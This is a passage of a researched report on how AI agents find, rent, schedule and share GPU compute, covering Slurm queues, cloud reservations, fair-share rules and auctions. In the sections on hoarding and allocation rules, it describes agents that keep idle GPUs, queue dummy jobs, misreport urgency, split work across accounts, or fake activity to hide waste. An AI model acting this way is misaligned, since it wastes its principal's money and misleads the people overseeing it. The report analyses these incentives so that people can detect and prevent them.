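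This proposal is also hard to enforce. If a cluster can't reliably recognise agents, it can't reliably apply rules that cover only them. A harness could identify itself, but users would have a reason to hide it if agents faced stricter limits. The researchers acknowledge that rate limits are difficult to apply too. Each tool call starts a new program, and one account may run several agents, so neither the program nor the account is a good unit to limit. A limit low enough to stop an agent from overloading the file system might also slow a legitimate parallel job.

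Several of the proposals would work without telling agents and people apart:

- The cluster could notify users when a job changes state, so that nobody needs to poll. People would benefit too, since scheduler commands, mostly checks on whether jobs had finished, were the majority of the commands they ran. But a notice that a job is still running would not reveal that its training has stopped improving.
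- The cluster could publish each GPU's memory, speed and connections, so that an agent doesn't request the newest chip for work that an older one would do equally well. Agents would still need short test runs to find out what a program requires, and these also take up capacity.
- Users could share a record of past failures and their fixes. Such a record might expose private data or unpublished ideas, and old advice could mislead agents after the cluster changes.

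The researchers also suggest allocating GPU memory and computing power separately. Only 21% of the jobs they examined, from agents and people together, made heavy use of both, and 44% used little of either. Current methods for dividing a GPU mostly split the two in fixed proportions.

Zheng and colleagues propose all of this as a research agenda and did not test any of it on the cluster. Notifications look like the safest to try first, because a site can offer them without changing anyone's priority.

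### Predicting how long a job will wait

Before submitting the job, the agent can run Slurm's sbatch command with the test-only option. Sigma2's *Useful Slurm commands and tools for managing jobs* explains that this option checks the script and estimates a start time without adding the job to the queue.

The estimated queue time can be badly wrong. Li (2021), in *estimate queue time using 'sbatch --test-only'*, compared eight estimates with the actual waits on two American clusters.

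| Cluster | Requested time | Estimated wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stampede2 | 10 min | 55 h 24 min | 2 min 49 s |
| Stampede2 | 10 min | 55 h 13 min | 58 s |
| Stampede2 | 10 min | 1 h 45 min | 2 s |
| Stampede2 | 10 min | 1 h 45 min | 4 s |
| Big Red 3 | 10 min | 18 h 42 min | 0 s |
| Big Red 3 | 60 min | 0 s | 7 min 11 s |
| Big Red 3 | 20 min | 0 s | 1 s |
| Big Red 3 | 60 min | 0 s | 22 min 15 s |

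The five large overestimates were all for ten-minute jobs, which fit easily into gaps in the schedule. In a reply that Li quotes, Michael Renfro suggests that the estimate may not account for backfilling. He adds that it can be too long because running jobs often end before their limits, or too short because new jobs with higher priority can push a waiting job back. Eight small jobs from 2021 can't establish how accurate the estimates are today, but they show that an agent shouldn't abandon a cluster because of one long estimated wait.

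Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) correct for this pessimism in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*. They trained one language model across the supercomputers Snellius (Netherlands), LUMI (Finland) and Frontier (United States). Their planner regularly requests test-only estimates for several job sizes and shortens them based on how much of the requested time recent jobs used. It then assigns work to the sites that should be available soonest.

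The training run was real, but the planner's reported benefit was calculated. Palanciyan and colleagues considered a training run that would take 1.11 days if both LUMI and Snellius were free. With a 40-hour queue at Snellius, starting on LUMI alone and adding Snellius later would take 2.28 days, 18% less than waiting for both. If the queue were at LUMI instead, Snellius would finish alone in 1.58 days, 43% less than waiting for both. The calculation takes the 40-hour wait as given and assumes that the sites never wait for each other. It therefore shows the value of starting early but doesn't test the planner's wait predictions.

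A site can also train a predictor on its own records. *Hyperion* (2026) describes a cluster whose submission scripts show users a job's predicted wait and run times. The wait model had an average R² of 0.87 for 2018 to 2023 when its inputs included the time of submission, and 0.33 when they did not, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Such scores need careful reading because jobs from one burst have closely related waits, and Garénaux and Bodin warn that results can mislead if a burst's jobs are split between the training and test data.

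### Choosing among several clusters

The agent must first rule out clusters that can't run the job. In *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) sent 11 scientific applications to six small cloud clusters with different processors, networks and memory. When the software matched each application's stated requirements to the clusters, 96 of 110 jobs ran, compared with 53 of 110 when it chose clusters at random. Most failures in the random group occurred because the program had been built for another type of processor, which a simple check can detect. The experiment did not take queue length into account.

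Among suitable clusters, one with a longer queue can sometimes start a job sooner. In *Diamond Agent*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) monitored four American supercomputers for 27 hours. One partition of DeltaAI typically had 823 waiting jobs but 35 free GPUs, while a partition of Anvil had fewer waiting jobs and only one free GPU. Many of the jobs waiting at DeltaAI may have needed more GPUs at once than were free.

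Their system, Diamond Agent, runs outside the clusters and submits jobs to them on the user's behalf. The language model may draft the smallest and largest useful request, but an ordinary program checks the draft against each site's rules and chooses the cluster. For every permitted option it estimates:

completion time = wait in the queue + running time + time to prepare the software

It then picks the option with the lowest total. The formula does not include the time needed to move data between sites.

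To test the choice, Xie and colleagues submitted the same job to every candidate site within seconds and recorded which copy finished first. They did this 19 times over about four hours, using 83 jobs that simply slept for three or five minutes.

| Way of choosing the site | Picked the fastest site | Median time to finish | Mean time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Delta | 0% | 227 s | 1,422 s |
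| Shortest queue | 47% | 322 s | 738 s |
| Diamond Agent's estimate | 47% | 196 s | 817 s |
| Fastest site, known afterwards | 100% | 194 s | 281 s |

The paper's main claim is that Diamond Agent cut the median delay 10.5-fold compared with the fastest site, from 42 seconds to four. Choosing the shortest queue did the same. The larger benefit was avoiding very long waits at a single fixed site. But Diamond Agent's mean delay was worse than the shortest-queue rule's, because it sent a few four-GPU jobs to sites where they waited a long time. The researcher's job needs eight GPUs, so the researcher's agent should trust these estimates less than the median suggests.

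In a separate test, Xie and colleagues found that requesting more GPUs can delay the result. Each doubling of the GPUs made a short training program run nearly twice as fast. But counting time in the queue, the program took 58 seconds with one GPU, 55 with two and 345 with four. Each figure is an average of only two or three runs, so one long wait could account for much of the difference.

Submitting copies everywhere was necessary for the measurement, but it would be a bad habit for agents because each copy takes a place in a queue. The scheduler has to plan other users' jobs around that copy until the agent cancels it.

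### Carrying on after preemption

Some partitions start jobs sooner but allow preemption, meaning the scheduler may take the machines back for more urgent work. An agent can accept this if it can save its progress and continue later.

Attar-Khorasani, Lieber and Ghiasvand (2026) built RASER, which lets groups of agents running as Slurm jobs resume their work after their time runs out. When Slurm signals that an agent's time is about to end, RASER saves the agent's state and files to shared storage and puts the job back in the queue, and the next run restores them. The agents take tasks from a common list, and if one shows no activity for three minutes, another may take over its task. An agent that is only waiting for a slow answer could therefore lose its task, and both agents might then do the same work.

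The researchers gave 15 agents 60 software-repair tasks. When each agent had four fixed tasks, the full set took an average of 43.7 minutes over five runs. With RASER it took 26.7 minutes, about 39% less. The gain came mainly from letting idle agents take work from the common list, and it does not measure how well RASER handles preemption. The agents using RASER also had more memory, 35 gigabytes in total compared with 30 for the other group.

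Attar-Khorasani and colleagues tested preemption separately by sending the warning signal to agents at random times. The agents recovered their state each time, but the paper doesn't report how much work they lost. The researchers estimate that restoring a checkpoint takes under 30 seconds on fast storage. No scheduler needed the machines during the test, so it doesn't measure how long a preempted job waits to run again.

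That wait could make the researcher's job miss its deadline even if the checkpoint works. The wall-time limit also no longer limits the job's total running time, because RASER saves and resubmits the job when it reaches the limit. The agent's instructions should therefore cap the number of restarts or the total GPU-hours, and set a time after which a restart is no longer worthwhile.

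## Reserving and buying GPU time

If the cluster can't finish the researcher's job by 9 a.m., her agent may be able to rent a server from a cloud company. Cloud companies offer the same GPUs on several terms, which differ mainly in who bears the risk. A customer who rents on demand may find no GPUs available, while one who books ahead has them but pays for them even if the job crashes in its first minute.

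### Four ways to rent

With on-demand rental, the customer gets a machine at once if one is free and pays the full hourly price until they stop it. Google Cloud promises only its best effort to have GPUs available on demand. It suggests trying its cheaper interruptible and queued options, which it designed to improve the chance of getting scarce hardware.

Interruptible machines run on spare capacity that the seller can take back at any time. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists discounts of 60% to 91% for most of them, and the prices can change up to once every 30 days. According to Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*, an interrupted machine gets at most 30 seconds to shut down. Customers can request a further 120 seconds' warning, but this feature is still in preview. Google says that interruptions are generally unlikely, but the probability varies by day and location, and customers can't find out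 why one happened.

The queued option, which Google calls flex-start, lets the customer request a number of GPUs for up to seven days. Google starts the machines when it has enough of them and doesn't take them back early. Google Cloud's *Schedule training jobs based on resource availability* explains how to limit the wait on the company's managed training service, where the default limit is one day. A limit of zero makes the job wait indefinitely, so an agent can't use zero to mean "start now or not at all." If the researcher's agent submits a job at 10 p.m. that must start by 3 a.m., it should set the limit to 18,000 seconds.

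Customers can also book GPUs for fixed dates. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, takes bookings that start up to eight weeks ahead (*Capacity Blocks for ML*) and last one to 14 days, or whole weeks up to 182 days (*How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*). Google's equivalent, calendar mode, allows bookings of one to 90 days.

| Way to rent | Commitment | Price | Cancelling | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
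| On demand (Google) | None | Full hourly price while the machine runs | Stop at any time | The customer stops the machine |
| Interruptible (Google) | None | Usually 60–91% below the on-demand price | Stop at any time | Google may stop the machine first, with up to 30 seconds to shut down |
| Queued until available (Google) | None, for runs of up to seven days | Up to 53% below the on-demand price on some machines | Stop early and pay only for the time used | Google deletes the machine when the requested time ends |
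| Fixed dates (Google) | 1–90 days | The whole period, from the start date | Only more than 30 days before the start, or within 24 hours of approval if the start is at least four days away | Google stops or deletes the machines |
| Fixed dates (AWS) | 1–182 days | The whole period, in advance | Impossible | AWS starts shutting down single servers 30 minutes before the end |

Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode* requires GPU bookings to start at least 87 hours after the request. That is less than the four days in its second cancellation rule, so a customer who books the earliest start can't cancel. An AWS block can start within 30 minutes if one is available, but the customer can't cancel, move or split it.

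Google also sells reservations that start immediately and have no end date. According to Google Cloud's *Use reservations with training*, the customer pays the on-demand rate until they delete the reservation, whether or not any job uses it. If an agent fails to delete a reservation it no longer needs, its principal keeps paying for it.

Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists H100s at $4.79 per GPU-hour with flex-start and $5.20 in calendar mode, which gives a known start date. Calendar mode costs about 9% more than flex-start for the eight-GPU H100 machine but 40% more for the newer B200 machine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a reserved H100 at $5.19 an hour in most US regions and $4.72 in London or Tokyo. Both companies had scheduled price updates for the autumn of 2026, so an agent should fetch the current prices before it buys.

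None of these options suits the researcher's job. Six hours of flex-start would cost $230, with no promise of a start by 3 a.m. Calendar mode has a one-day minimum, which costs $998, and couldn't start that night. A one-day AWS block would cost $997. To stay within the $150 cap, the agent has to find eight GPUs for at most about $3.12 per hour each, which means trying smaller cloud companies or interruptible machines.

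### From price list to release

The agent first needs to find out which GPUs are available and at what price. dstack's *Infrastructure orchestration is an agent skill* describes an open-source program that searches several clouds with one command. Its sample output lists H100s at $2.19, $2.39 and $2.95 an hour, none of them interruptible. At the lowest price, 48 GPU-hours would cost $105. But each machine in the sample has only one GPU, and training across eight machines requires fast connections between them, so the agent should search for servers with eight GPUs instead.

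When choosing hardware, the agent should compare the cost of completing the job, because a chip that is cheaper to rent may take much longer. Red Hat, a software company, ran the same small training program on an H100 and an older A100. In five minutes, the H100 completed 943 steps, about 2.5 times as many as the A100's 384. At Google's flex-start prices, an H100 costs twice as much as an A100 with the same amount of memory, so each step costs about 19% less on the H100. Red Hat also reports that the H100 processed 3.8 times as many tokens per second, which doesn't match the step counts but would make the H100's cost advantage larger.

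Before committing money, the agent should check the job against its budget. SF Compute's *Autoresearch* describes a GPU rental service for agents. The company says the service compares each job's worst-case cost with the remaining spending cap and rejects the job if the cost is higher. The agent can override the rejection for one submission with the "force" option. The cap can still stop a running machine, but a principal who wants the agent to ask first can't rely on this check alone.

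Slow payments can lead an agent to order twice. AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing* explains that a new booking stays "payment-pending" while AWS collects the money, which can take up to 12 hours. An agent that mistook this for a failed order and bought another one-day block would spend a second $997 that its principal couldn't recover. SF Compute requires an identifier with each job submission, which protects against duplicates as it does for other repeated requests.

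Hyperbolic, another seller, describes a toolkit that also lets the agent pay. The agent lists the available GPUs, buys credits with a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value), rents a machine and logs in to it without human involvement. Hyperbolic claims this is the first AI agent able to acquire its own computing resources, but it reports no tests of how well the agent chooses.

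On AWS, a server uses a reservation only if the agent names that reservation when it launches the server. On Google's training service, a job that may use any matching reservation falls back to on-demand capacity when the reservation is full, and the principal then pays for on-demand machines as well as the reservation. Naming one specific reservation prevents this fallback.

An agent using an interruptible machine should save the job's state at regular intervals, because a large checkpoint can take too long to save once the warning arrives. SF Compute reports that it uploads disk snapshots of 32 to 35 GB to its central storage at about 110 MB per second. At that speed, it could upload only about 3 GB in 30 seconds, and 35 GB would take more than five minutes. Jobs on fixed bookings also need a final save before the booking ends. On the last day, AWS begins shutting servers down at 11:00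 UTC and sends a warning ten minutes before.

The purchase ends when the agent copies its results elsewhere and releases the machine. SF Compute stops an idle eight-GPU machine after 20 minutes by default and keeps its files. dstack lets a person set maximum idle and run times in advance. Modal, which also rents GPUs to agents, says it releases them automatically when the work is done. These limits help because an agent may not release a machine on its own. SF Compute warns in its instructions that agents can hesitate to run commands with names like "delete" and leave machines running at the customer's expense, though it gives no figures.

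### What agents have done with GPUs of their own

None of these companies publishes a test of how well agents buy capacity. The closest evidence comes from autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that is separate from SF Compute's service. An agent edits a program that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes, keeps the change if the model improves, and then tries another change.

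Red Hat ran an autoresearch agent on one H100 GPU for about 24 hours. People had chosen the hardware, so the agent made no decisions about capacity. It completed 198 experiments and kept 29 changes, which together reduced the model's error measure by 2.3%. Each experiment trained for five minutes, for a total of 16.5 hours. The GPU spent the rest of the time loading or evaluating models, or idle while the agent planned its next change.

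SkyPilot, which develops software for running jobs across clouds, gave an agent 16 GPUs instead of one. The agent reached the same best result in about eight hours, compared with about 72 hours for a simulated one-GPU run. According to a summary on daily.dev, the agent ran about 910 experiments in waves of 10 to 13. It also worked out, without prompting, that it could screen ideas on H100s and confirm the best ones on the more expensive H200s.

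The faster run used 16 GPUs for eight hours, or 128 GPU-hours, 78% more than the 72 GPU-hours of the one-GPU run. Its 910 experiments account for about 76 GPU-hours of training, so if the agent held all 16 GPUs throughout, the GPUs spent about 59% of the time training. Saving 64 hours may well justify the extra cost. But SkyPilot was demonstrating its own product, the slower run was simulated, and the agent didn't have to decide how many GPUs to pay for.

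Two benchmarks test skills that an agent needs to rent GPUs, though neither has agents rent any. *EcoAgent-Bench* puts a price on each action in its 304 tasks and varies the budget to see whether agents choose different tools. *BAGEN* (2026) asks models to estimate the budget a task will need or declare it impossible. It then measures how many tokens they would save by stopping failed runs early, and how often they would abandon runs that were going to succeed.

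Using a language model for every decision can also be too expensive. *HELIOS* (2026) considers 200 cloud services that each need a capacity decision every five minutes, or 57,600 decisions a day in total. Asking a leading model each time would cost $500 to $1,000 a day, while the machines cost $240 to $520. *HELIOS* instead has the model write a program of about 40 lines that makes the decisions. At the same prices, a decision on the researcher's single purchase would cost one or two cents, which is cheap enough for the model to compare offers itself.

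### When a reservation is worth its price

An agent that reserves *H* GPU-hours at *r* each pays *rH*, however many it uses. If it expects to use *U* of them and the on-demand price is *d*, the reservation is cheaper when *rH* < *dU*, or:

*U* / *H* > *r* / *d*

Reserving saves money if the share of reserved time you expect to use is greater than the reserved price divided by the on-demand price. With Google's largest calendar-mode discount of 53%, the break-even point is 47% use.

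Suppose the agent reserves eight GPUs for 24 hours at $4 per GPU-hour. The 192 GPU-hours cost $768. If the agent uses 60% of them, each GPU-hour it uses costs $768 / 115.2 = $6.67. If on-demand GPU-hours cost $5 each, the reservation breaks even when the agent uses 80% of the reserved hours.

| Share used | Useful GPU-hours | Reserved cost per useful GPU-hour | Total cost on demand at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
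| 40% | 76.8 | $10.00 | $384 |
| 60% | 115.2 | $6.67 | $576 |
| 80% | 153.6 | $5.00 | $768 |
| 100% | 192 | $4.00 | $960 |

When deciding whether to reserve GPUs, an agent should count only the hours in which it expects them to do useful work. If it multiplies an inflated runtime estimate by the number of GPUs, almost any reservation will seem worthwhile.

The break-even point also changes when either price changes. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that AWS had raised one Capacity Block rate from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, or 15%. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* notes that AWS had cut some on-demand GPU prices by up to 45% a few months earlier. If both changes applied in full to the same machine, a break-even point of 45% would have risen to 94%. An agent still using the 45% threshold would then reserve far too often.

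The rule assumes that on-demand capacity will be available, which was often untrue in 2026. Let *q* be the probability that the seller refuses the on-demand request, and *L* the principal's loss if the job can't run. The reservation is then worth buying if:

*rH* < (1 − *q*)*dU* + *qL*

At 60% use, the reservation in the example costs $192 more than on-demand capacity. With a 20% chance of refusal, the reservation is still worth buying if missing the job would cost the principal more than $1,536. With a 50% chance, the threshold falls to $960. The agent can estimate *q* from recent refusals, but the principal has to supply *L*, because the agent can't tell what a missed deadline would cost her.

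If a booking costs more than the alternative even when the agent uses every hour it reserves, its only advantage is certainty, so the agent should book only if it needs the machines on a particular date. Google's calendar mode is an example, because flex-start is cheaper per hour on every GPU machine that both options offer.

### Why an agent keeps GPUs it isn't using

Suppose the agent finishes an experiment on eight rented GPUs at 1 a.m. and will need them again at 3 a.m. At $4 per GPU-hour, keeping them costs 8 × 2 × $4 = $64. If the agent releases them, there is a 5% chance that it won't get them back, which would cost the researcher $400. The expected loss from releasing them is $20, less than the $64 cost of keeping them, so the agent should release them. Keeping them would make sense only if the chance of losing them were above 16%.

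An agent told only to finish the job has a reason to keep the GPUs, just as it has a reason to request too many. The researcher pays the $64, and it doesn't count against the agent's success, so keeping the GPUs looks better to the agent whenever releasing them poses any risk to the job.

People have the same reason to hoard GPUs. A customer who needs 16 and has found eight will hold on to them until the rest appear. Google's flex-start removes that reason because the customer pays nothing until all the machines are ready. *Dynamic Workload Scheduler* (Lohmeyer and Ionita, 2023), Google's announcement of flex-start, quotes a start-up founder who no longer had to pay for idle GPUs while refreshing a page in the hope of getting more.

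Some sellers encourage agents to request more GPU time. SF Compute tells agents to submit work even when its machines are busy, because it adds machines when the queue grows. Queueing is free, and the company recommends submitting eight jobs together instead of one after another. That is reasonable if the agent needs all eight, but SF Compute earns more when agents submit more, and an agent that queues jobs it may never need makes demand look higher than it is.

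### Detecting and discouraging hoarding

The simplest sign of waste is the idle share, the fraction of reserved GPU-hours that did no useful work. AWS bills the used and unused hours of each Capacity Block on separate lines, but it counts an hour as used if the server was running, even if its GPUs did nothing. In AWS's billing example, a customer reserves 192 server-hours and runs the servers for 188. The idle share looks like 2% on the bill, but it could be nearly 100% if the GPUs did little work while the servers were running.

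Measurements of GPU activity can help show whether an agent is hoarding machines. dstack reports each GPU's utilisation, and SF Compute marks a machine as busy or idle based on recent activity. Low activity doesn't always indicate hoarding, because the machine may be downloading data or installing software. An agent could also keep a GPU busy with pointless calculations. The principal should therefore also check whether the job is producing checkpoints or results.

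A principal can also look for several extensions in a row with no new job or file between them, which suggests the agent is paying for time it isn't using. One extension before a planned experiment is normal. SF Compute lets an agent pay to keep an idle machine awake, and warns against running a "sleep" command instead, because that costs just as much and looks like work in the records.

Duplicate bookings occur when two reservations cover the same job at the same time. An agent may create them by repeating an order that seemed to fail, or by queueing with two sellers and keeping both machines when they become available. Labelling each booking with the job's identifier makes duplicates easy to find if the principal can see every account the agent uses.

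Releasing GPUs early saves money when the capacity is on-demand or flex-start, but not when it is an AWS block, because the principal has already paid for it. An idle block may be the result of an earlier mistake. Google lets customers share a calendar booking with up to 100 other projects in the same organisation, so that those projects can use the spare hours.

An agent that is charged for idle time may still hold on to its GPUs because it might not get them back. SF Compute says it restarts stopped machines before creating new ones, and that it gives the agent an estimated wait when a machine stops. An agent that can rely on this priority has less reason to keep an idle machine running. Principals can also set spending caps or make grants expire, so the agent has to justify keeping its GPUs.

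Resale lowers the cost of booking too much. If the agent could sell unused hours at a price *s* below the reserved price, the break-even share would become:

(*r* − *s*) / (*d* − *s*)

If unused time can be resold at $2 per GPU-hour, the example's break-even point falls from 80% to 67% use. At 60% use, selling the 76.8 unused GPU-hours would bring in $154 and cut the cost of each useful GPU-hour from $6.67 to $5.33. The spare hours would also go to someone who needs them.

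If the resale price rises above the reserved price, an agent can profit by booking GPUs it never intends to use. This is a real possibility when rents climb within months. A seller could prevent it by buying back unused hours at no more than the original price, which would still reward early release.

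## Dividing capacity among competing agents

Whether the researcher's job starts by 3 a.m. depends on who else is waiting and how the laboratory's cluster chooses between them. The owner of scarce machines can serve requests by order of arrival, assigned priority, fair share or price. Each rule relies on different information from the agents, and an agent told only to finish its job may do better by misreporting it.

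| Rule | What the agent reveals | What it can gain by misreporting | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | When it wants capacity, and how much | An earlier place, by queueing for work it may never run | Users who ask only when they have real work |
| Assigned priority | How urgent the job is, or what kind of job it is | A start ahead of more urgent jobs | Users who describe their jobs honestly |
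| Fair share | Whose account it uses | A larger share, by splitting work among several accounts | Users with one account |
| Price | How much it would pay | A lower price, if winners pay their own bids | The seller, and sometimes a rival who needed the capacity more |

First come, first served takes no account of urgency and favours whoever asks first, which is often an agent. On Harvard's cluster, agents resubmitted jobs in about half the time people took. An agent can also queue a dummy job at 8 p.m. in case it needs a server at 3 a.m.

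Assigned priority works only while most claims of urgency are true. If every agent marks its job urgent, the jobs run in the same order as before, and the one with a real deadline has no advantage. An agent can also gain priority dishonestly by passing off production work as a trial run. An administrator can't check hundreds of claims a night, but could give each principal a monthly allowance of, say, 50 urgent GPU-hours. An agent that uses them up on a routine job has none left for an emergency.

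### Fair share and the choice of unit

Fair share replaces the agent's claims with a record of past use. Slurm's classic formula is:

*F* = 2^(−*U*/*S*)

*S* is the account's assigned share of the cluster, *U* is its share of recent use, and *F* is a score between 0 and 1 that counts towards the priority of the account's jobs. An account that has used exactly its share scores 0.5. If two groups each have a share of one half, the one that has used 75% of recent computing time scores 0.35 and the other 0.71. Older use counts for less. With a half-life of 14 days, as on Jean Zay, 480 GPU-hours used four weeks ago count as 120.

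Because the scheduler itself measures how much capacity each agent uses, an agent can lie about little except its identity. Suppose a cluster gives every agent an equal share, and one principal runs nine agents while another runs one. The nine agents get 90% of the capacity, even if they are doing a job that one agent could have done. If the cluster divides capacity among principals first, each principal gets 50%, and each of the nine agents gets about 5.6%. If the first principal then starts a tenth agent, it takes capacity only from that principal's other nine.

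Dividing capacity by principal also has problems. One person may open two accounts, and a laboratory of 50 people that counts as one principal gets no more capacity than a single student. Administrators therefore need to know who is behind each account and may need to give some accounts a larger *S*.

### Sharing several resources at once

A fair-share rule that counts only GPU-hours lets an agent take most of the memory without lowering its priority. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule for dividing several resources together. A user's dominant resource is the one it takes the largest fraction of, and the rule makes that fraction equal for all users.

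Suppose a cluster has 16 GPUs and 1,600 GB of memory. A training agent's jobs each need 2 GPUs and 50 GB, so its dominant resource, the one it needs the largest share of, is GPUs. A data agent's jobs each need 1 GPU and 300 GB, so its dominant resource is memory. Dominant resource fairness equalizes the agents' shares of their dominant resources. The training agent runs six jobs using 12 GPUs and the data agent runs four jobs using 1,200 GB, so each has 75% of its dominant resource. If the cluster gave each agent half of everything, the training agent would run only four jobs and the data agent only two.

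If the training agent exaggerates and claims that each job needs 3 GPUs, the rule allots it resources for only four jobs instead of six. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that no user can gain by misstating what its jobs need, provided the jobs use resources in fixed proportions and can be divided finely. The proof assumes that each user has one identity. If the data agent registers twice, its share of the memory rises to about 89%, and the training agent falls from six jobs to the equivalent of about three and a half.

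### A truthful auction for two servers

None of these calculations accounts for how much harm a delay would do. The researcher's group might have a low fair-share score on the night of her deadline. Pricing capacity lets her agent show that tonight matters more than last week by bidding more, though it may also give the agent a reason to bid less than the job is worth.

Suppose two identical servers are free for the night and three agents each need one. The jobs are worth $10, $7 and $4 to their principals, and the agents secretly bid those amounts. The two highest bidders win and each pay the highest losing bid, $4, so their principals gain $6 and $3.

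No agent can do better by lying about what its job is worth. If the agent with the $7 job bids $5, it still wins and still pays $4. If it bids $3, it loses the server and the $3 it would have gained. If the agent with the $4 job bids $8, it wins but has to pay $7, which is $3 more than its job is worth. But if winners paid their own bids, the agent with the $10 job would try to guess the highest losing bid and offer slightly more.

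The $4 charge also equals the loss that each winner causes the other agents. Without the $10 agent, the other two would both get servers, worth $11 to them in total. With the $10 agent, only the $7 agent gets one, so the other two lose $4 in total. The same calculation for the $7 agent gives $14 − $10 = $4. Economists call charges set this way Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments.

Charging winners the highest losing bid for each server makes honest bidding the best strategy only if each agent wants just one server. Suppose two servers are available, and one agent values the first at $10 and a second at $7. Its only rival bids $4 for one server. If the agent bids honestly, it wins both for $8 and gains $9. If it bids for only one, there is no losing bid, so it gets that server free and gains $10. VCG payments remove this incentive by charging the agent $4 in total for both servers, the value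 the rival loses by not getting one, so the agent gains $13 by bidding honestly.

### Computing markets from 1968 to Spawn

*A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) described an auction for blocks of time on a PDP-1, which served one user at a time. The price rose and fell with demand, and the organisers could give users with more important projects higher priority. The auction also avoided the regular swings in use that monthly allocation schemes often caused.

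Miller and Drexler (1988) argued more broadly, in *Markets and Computation*, that prices can combine many local decisions into effective overall behaviour, which suits large systems without central control. Their companion paper, *Incentive Engineering* (1988), proposed scheduling processors by auction. It predicted that if programs paid real money and owners could add machines, the average price of processor time would eventually reflect the cost of adding processors. In 2026, however, owners often could not add processors quickly.

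*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) created a market for time on idle workstations. Each machine auctioned its next slice of time, often a minute long. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, or nothing if it had no rival. Administrators decided how much money each user received, and users could earn more by selling time on their own machines. A program split its money among its subtasks, so starting more of them did not increase its total budget. A similar arrangement would stop a principal from gaining capacity by running nine agents instead of one.

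| Test of Spawn | Ratio of funding | Ratio of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 workstations or fewer, new task with most of the money | 7 : 2 : 1 | New task got about 60%, against a fair 70% |
| 36 simulated machines | 10 : 5 : 1 | 12.1 : 4.7 : 1 |
| 64 simulated machines | 3 : 2 : 1 | 2.95 : 1.77 : 1 |
| One auction repeated many times | 3 : 2 : 1 | 3.43 : 2.00 : 1 |

Tasks received machine time roughly in proportion to their funding, and the system's overhead was about 10%. When a new task doubled the money entering a six-machine network, the average price doubled within a few rounds. Prices could still be erratic. When three bidders in the repeated auction received $1, $2 and $3 per round, the price averaged $6 but swung between $3 and $8.

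These results are weaker evidence for auctions than they appear, because every subtask in the fairness tests bid all its money, so its bid reflected its budget and not its urgency. Waldspurger and colleagues themselves proposed dropping the auctions and dividing time in proportion to funding, which would avoid the price swings and the extra messages. Their proposal is close to a weighted fair-share rule. An auction improves on such a rule only if agents save money for the hours when they need capacity most.

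Nisan (1998) implemented several types of auction for computing and found support for them in mathematical analysis and simulations. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005) that such projects reappeared every few years but had not caught on in practice.

### Bidding for a place in the model's queue

*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction for calls waiting for a language model. Most major providers sell faster service in two or three tiers at fixed prices, so users have little way to show that one call is slightly more urgent than another. In the auction, each call's bid is the value of moving it from the back of the waiting batch to the front, and moving it halfway is worth half the bid.

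The auction keeps calls with the same opening text together and uses bids only to order the groups, then the subgroups and calls within them. At each level, the group with the highest average bid goes first. Serving calls strictly by bid would waste computing time, because when unrelated calls come between calls with the same opening, that text may drop out of the server's prompt cache and have to be processed again.

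To see why the average matters, suppose group A has *a* calls whose bids total *P*, and group B has *b* calls whose bids total *Q*. Putting A first moves each of its calls ahead of *b* others, which adds value in proportion to *bP*. Putting B first adds *aQ*. A should go first if *bP* > *aQ*, or:

*P*/*a* > *Q*/*b*

Harris and colleagues prove that applying this comparison at every level gives the most valuable order that keeps the groups together. This order is always worth at least half as much as the best unrestricted order, because any permitted order can also run in reverse. A call with 30% of the others behind it then has 70% behind it. The values of the two orders add up to the sum of all the bids, so the better one is worth at least half that sum.

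The payments are VCG payments. Each user pays for the harm their bids do to other users, compared with an auction in which the same calls are present but that user bids zero. Suppose three users submit one unrelated call each and bid $10, $7 and $4:

| Bid | Place | Value of the place | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | First | $10.00 | $5.50 | $4.50 |
| $7 | Second | $3.50 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
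| $4 | Last | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the $10 user bid zero, the others would move up to places worth $7 and $2, or $9 in total. With the $10 bid, they get a combined $3.50, so the $10 user pays the $5.50 difference. The fastest version of the software computes all the payments for 1,024 calls in 34 milliseconds.

If another call bids nothing but shares a long opening with the $10 call, the pair's average bid is $5, so the $7 call goes first, followed by the $10 call, the free call and the $4 call. The free call goes ahead of the $4 call because of the $10 call's bid. Harris and colleagues prove that users can't gain by misstating their bids, but they assume the calls themselves are fixed, so the proof doesn't rule out gains from adding calls or changing how they begin.

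### An agent that bids within a budget

Honest bidding can use up a fixed budget too early. Harris and colleagues therefore designed a bidding agent, an ordinary algorithm that scales down the value of every call by the same factor:

bid = value / (1 + *μ*)

The agent starts with *μ* = 0. After each batch, it adds *η* × (payment − target) to *μ*, but never lets *μ* fall below zero. The target is the budget divided by the number of batches, and *η* controls how quickly the agent adjusts. Suppose the target is $3.50, *η* is 0.1 and the agent pays $5.50 for the first batch. *μ* rises to 0.2, so the agent now bids $10 / 1.2 = $8.33 for a call worth $10. If it later spends less than the target, its bids rise again. If its planned bids for a batch total more than the remaining budget, it bids zero.

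If demand and rival bids vary randomly around a stable pattern, the bound on the agent's average loss per batch, compared with perfect hindsight, shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of batches, so a hundred times as many batches reduces it to about a tenth. This guarantee is more useful for a service with steady traffic than for the researcher's agent, which has only one urgent night of work.

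### What the inference auction achieved

Harris and colleagues tested the auction on one H100 GPU running a 32-billion-parameter model, with 1,024 calls waiting. They built the calls from published test questions and recorded agent sessions. They drew the calls' values at random and assumed that bids were honest. In the test below, half of the calls shared a long opening with other calls.

| Order of service | Total value | Prompt tokens reused | Time to finish |
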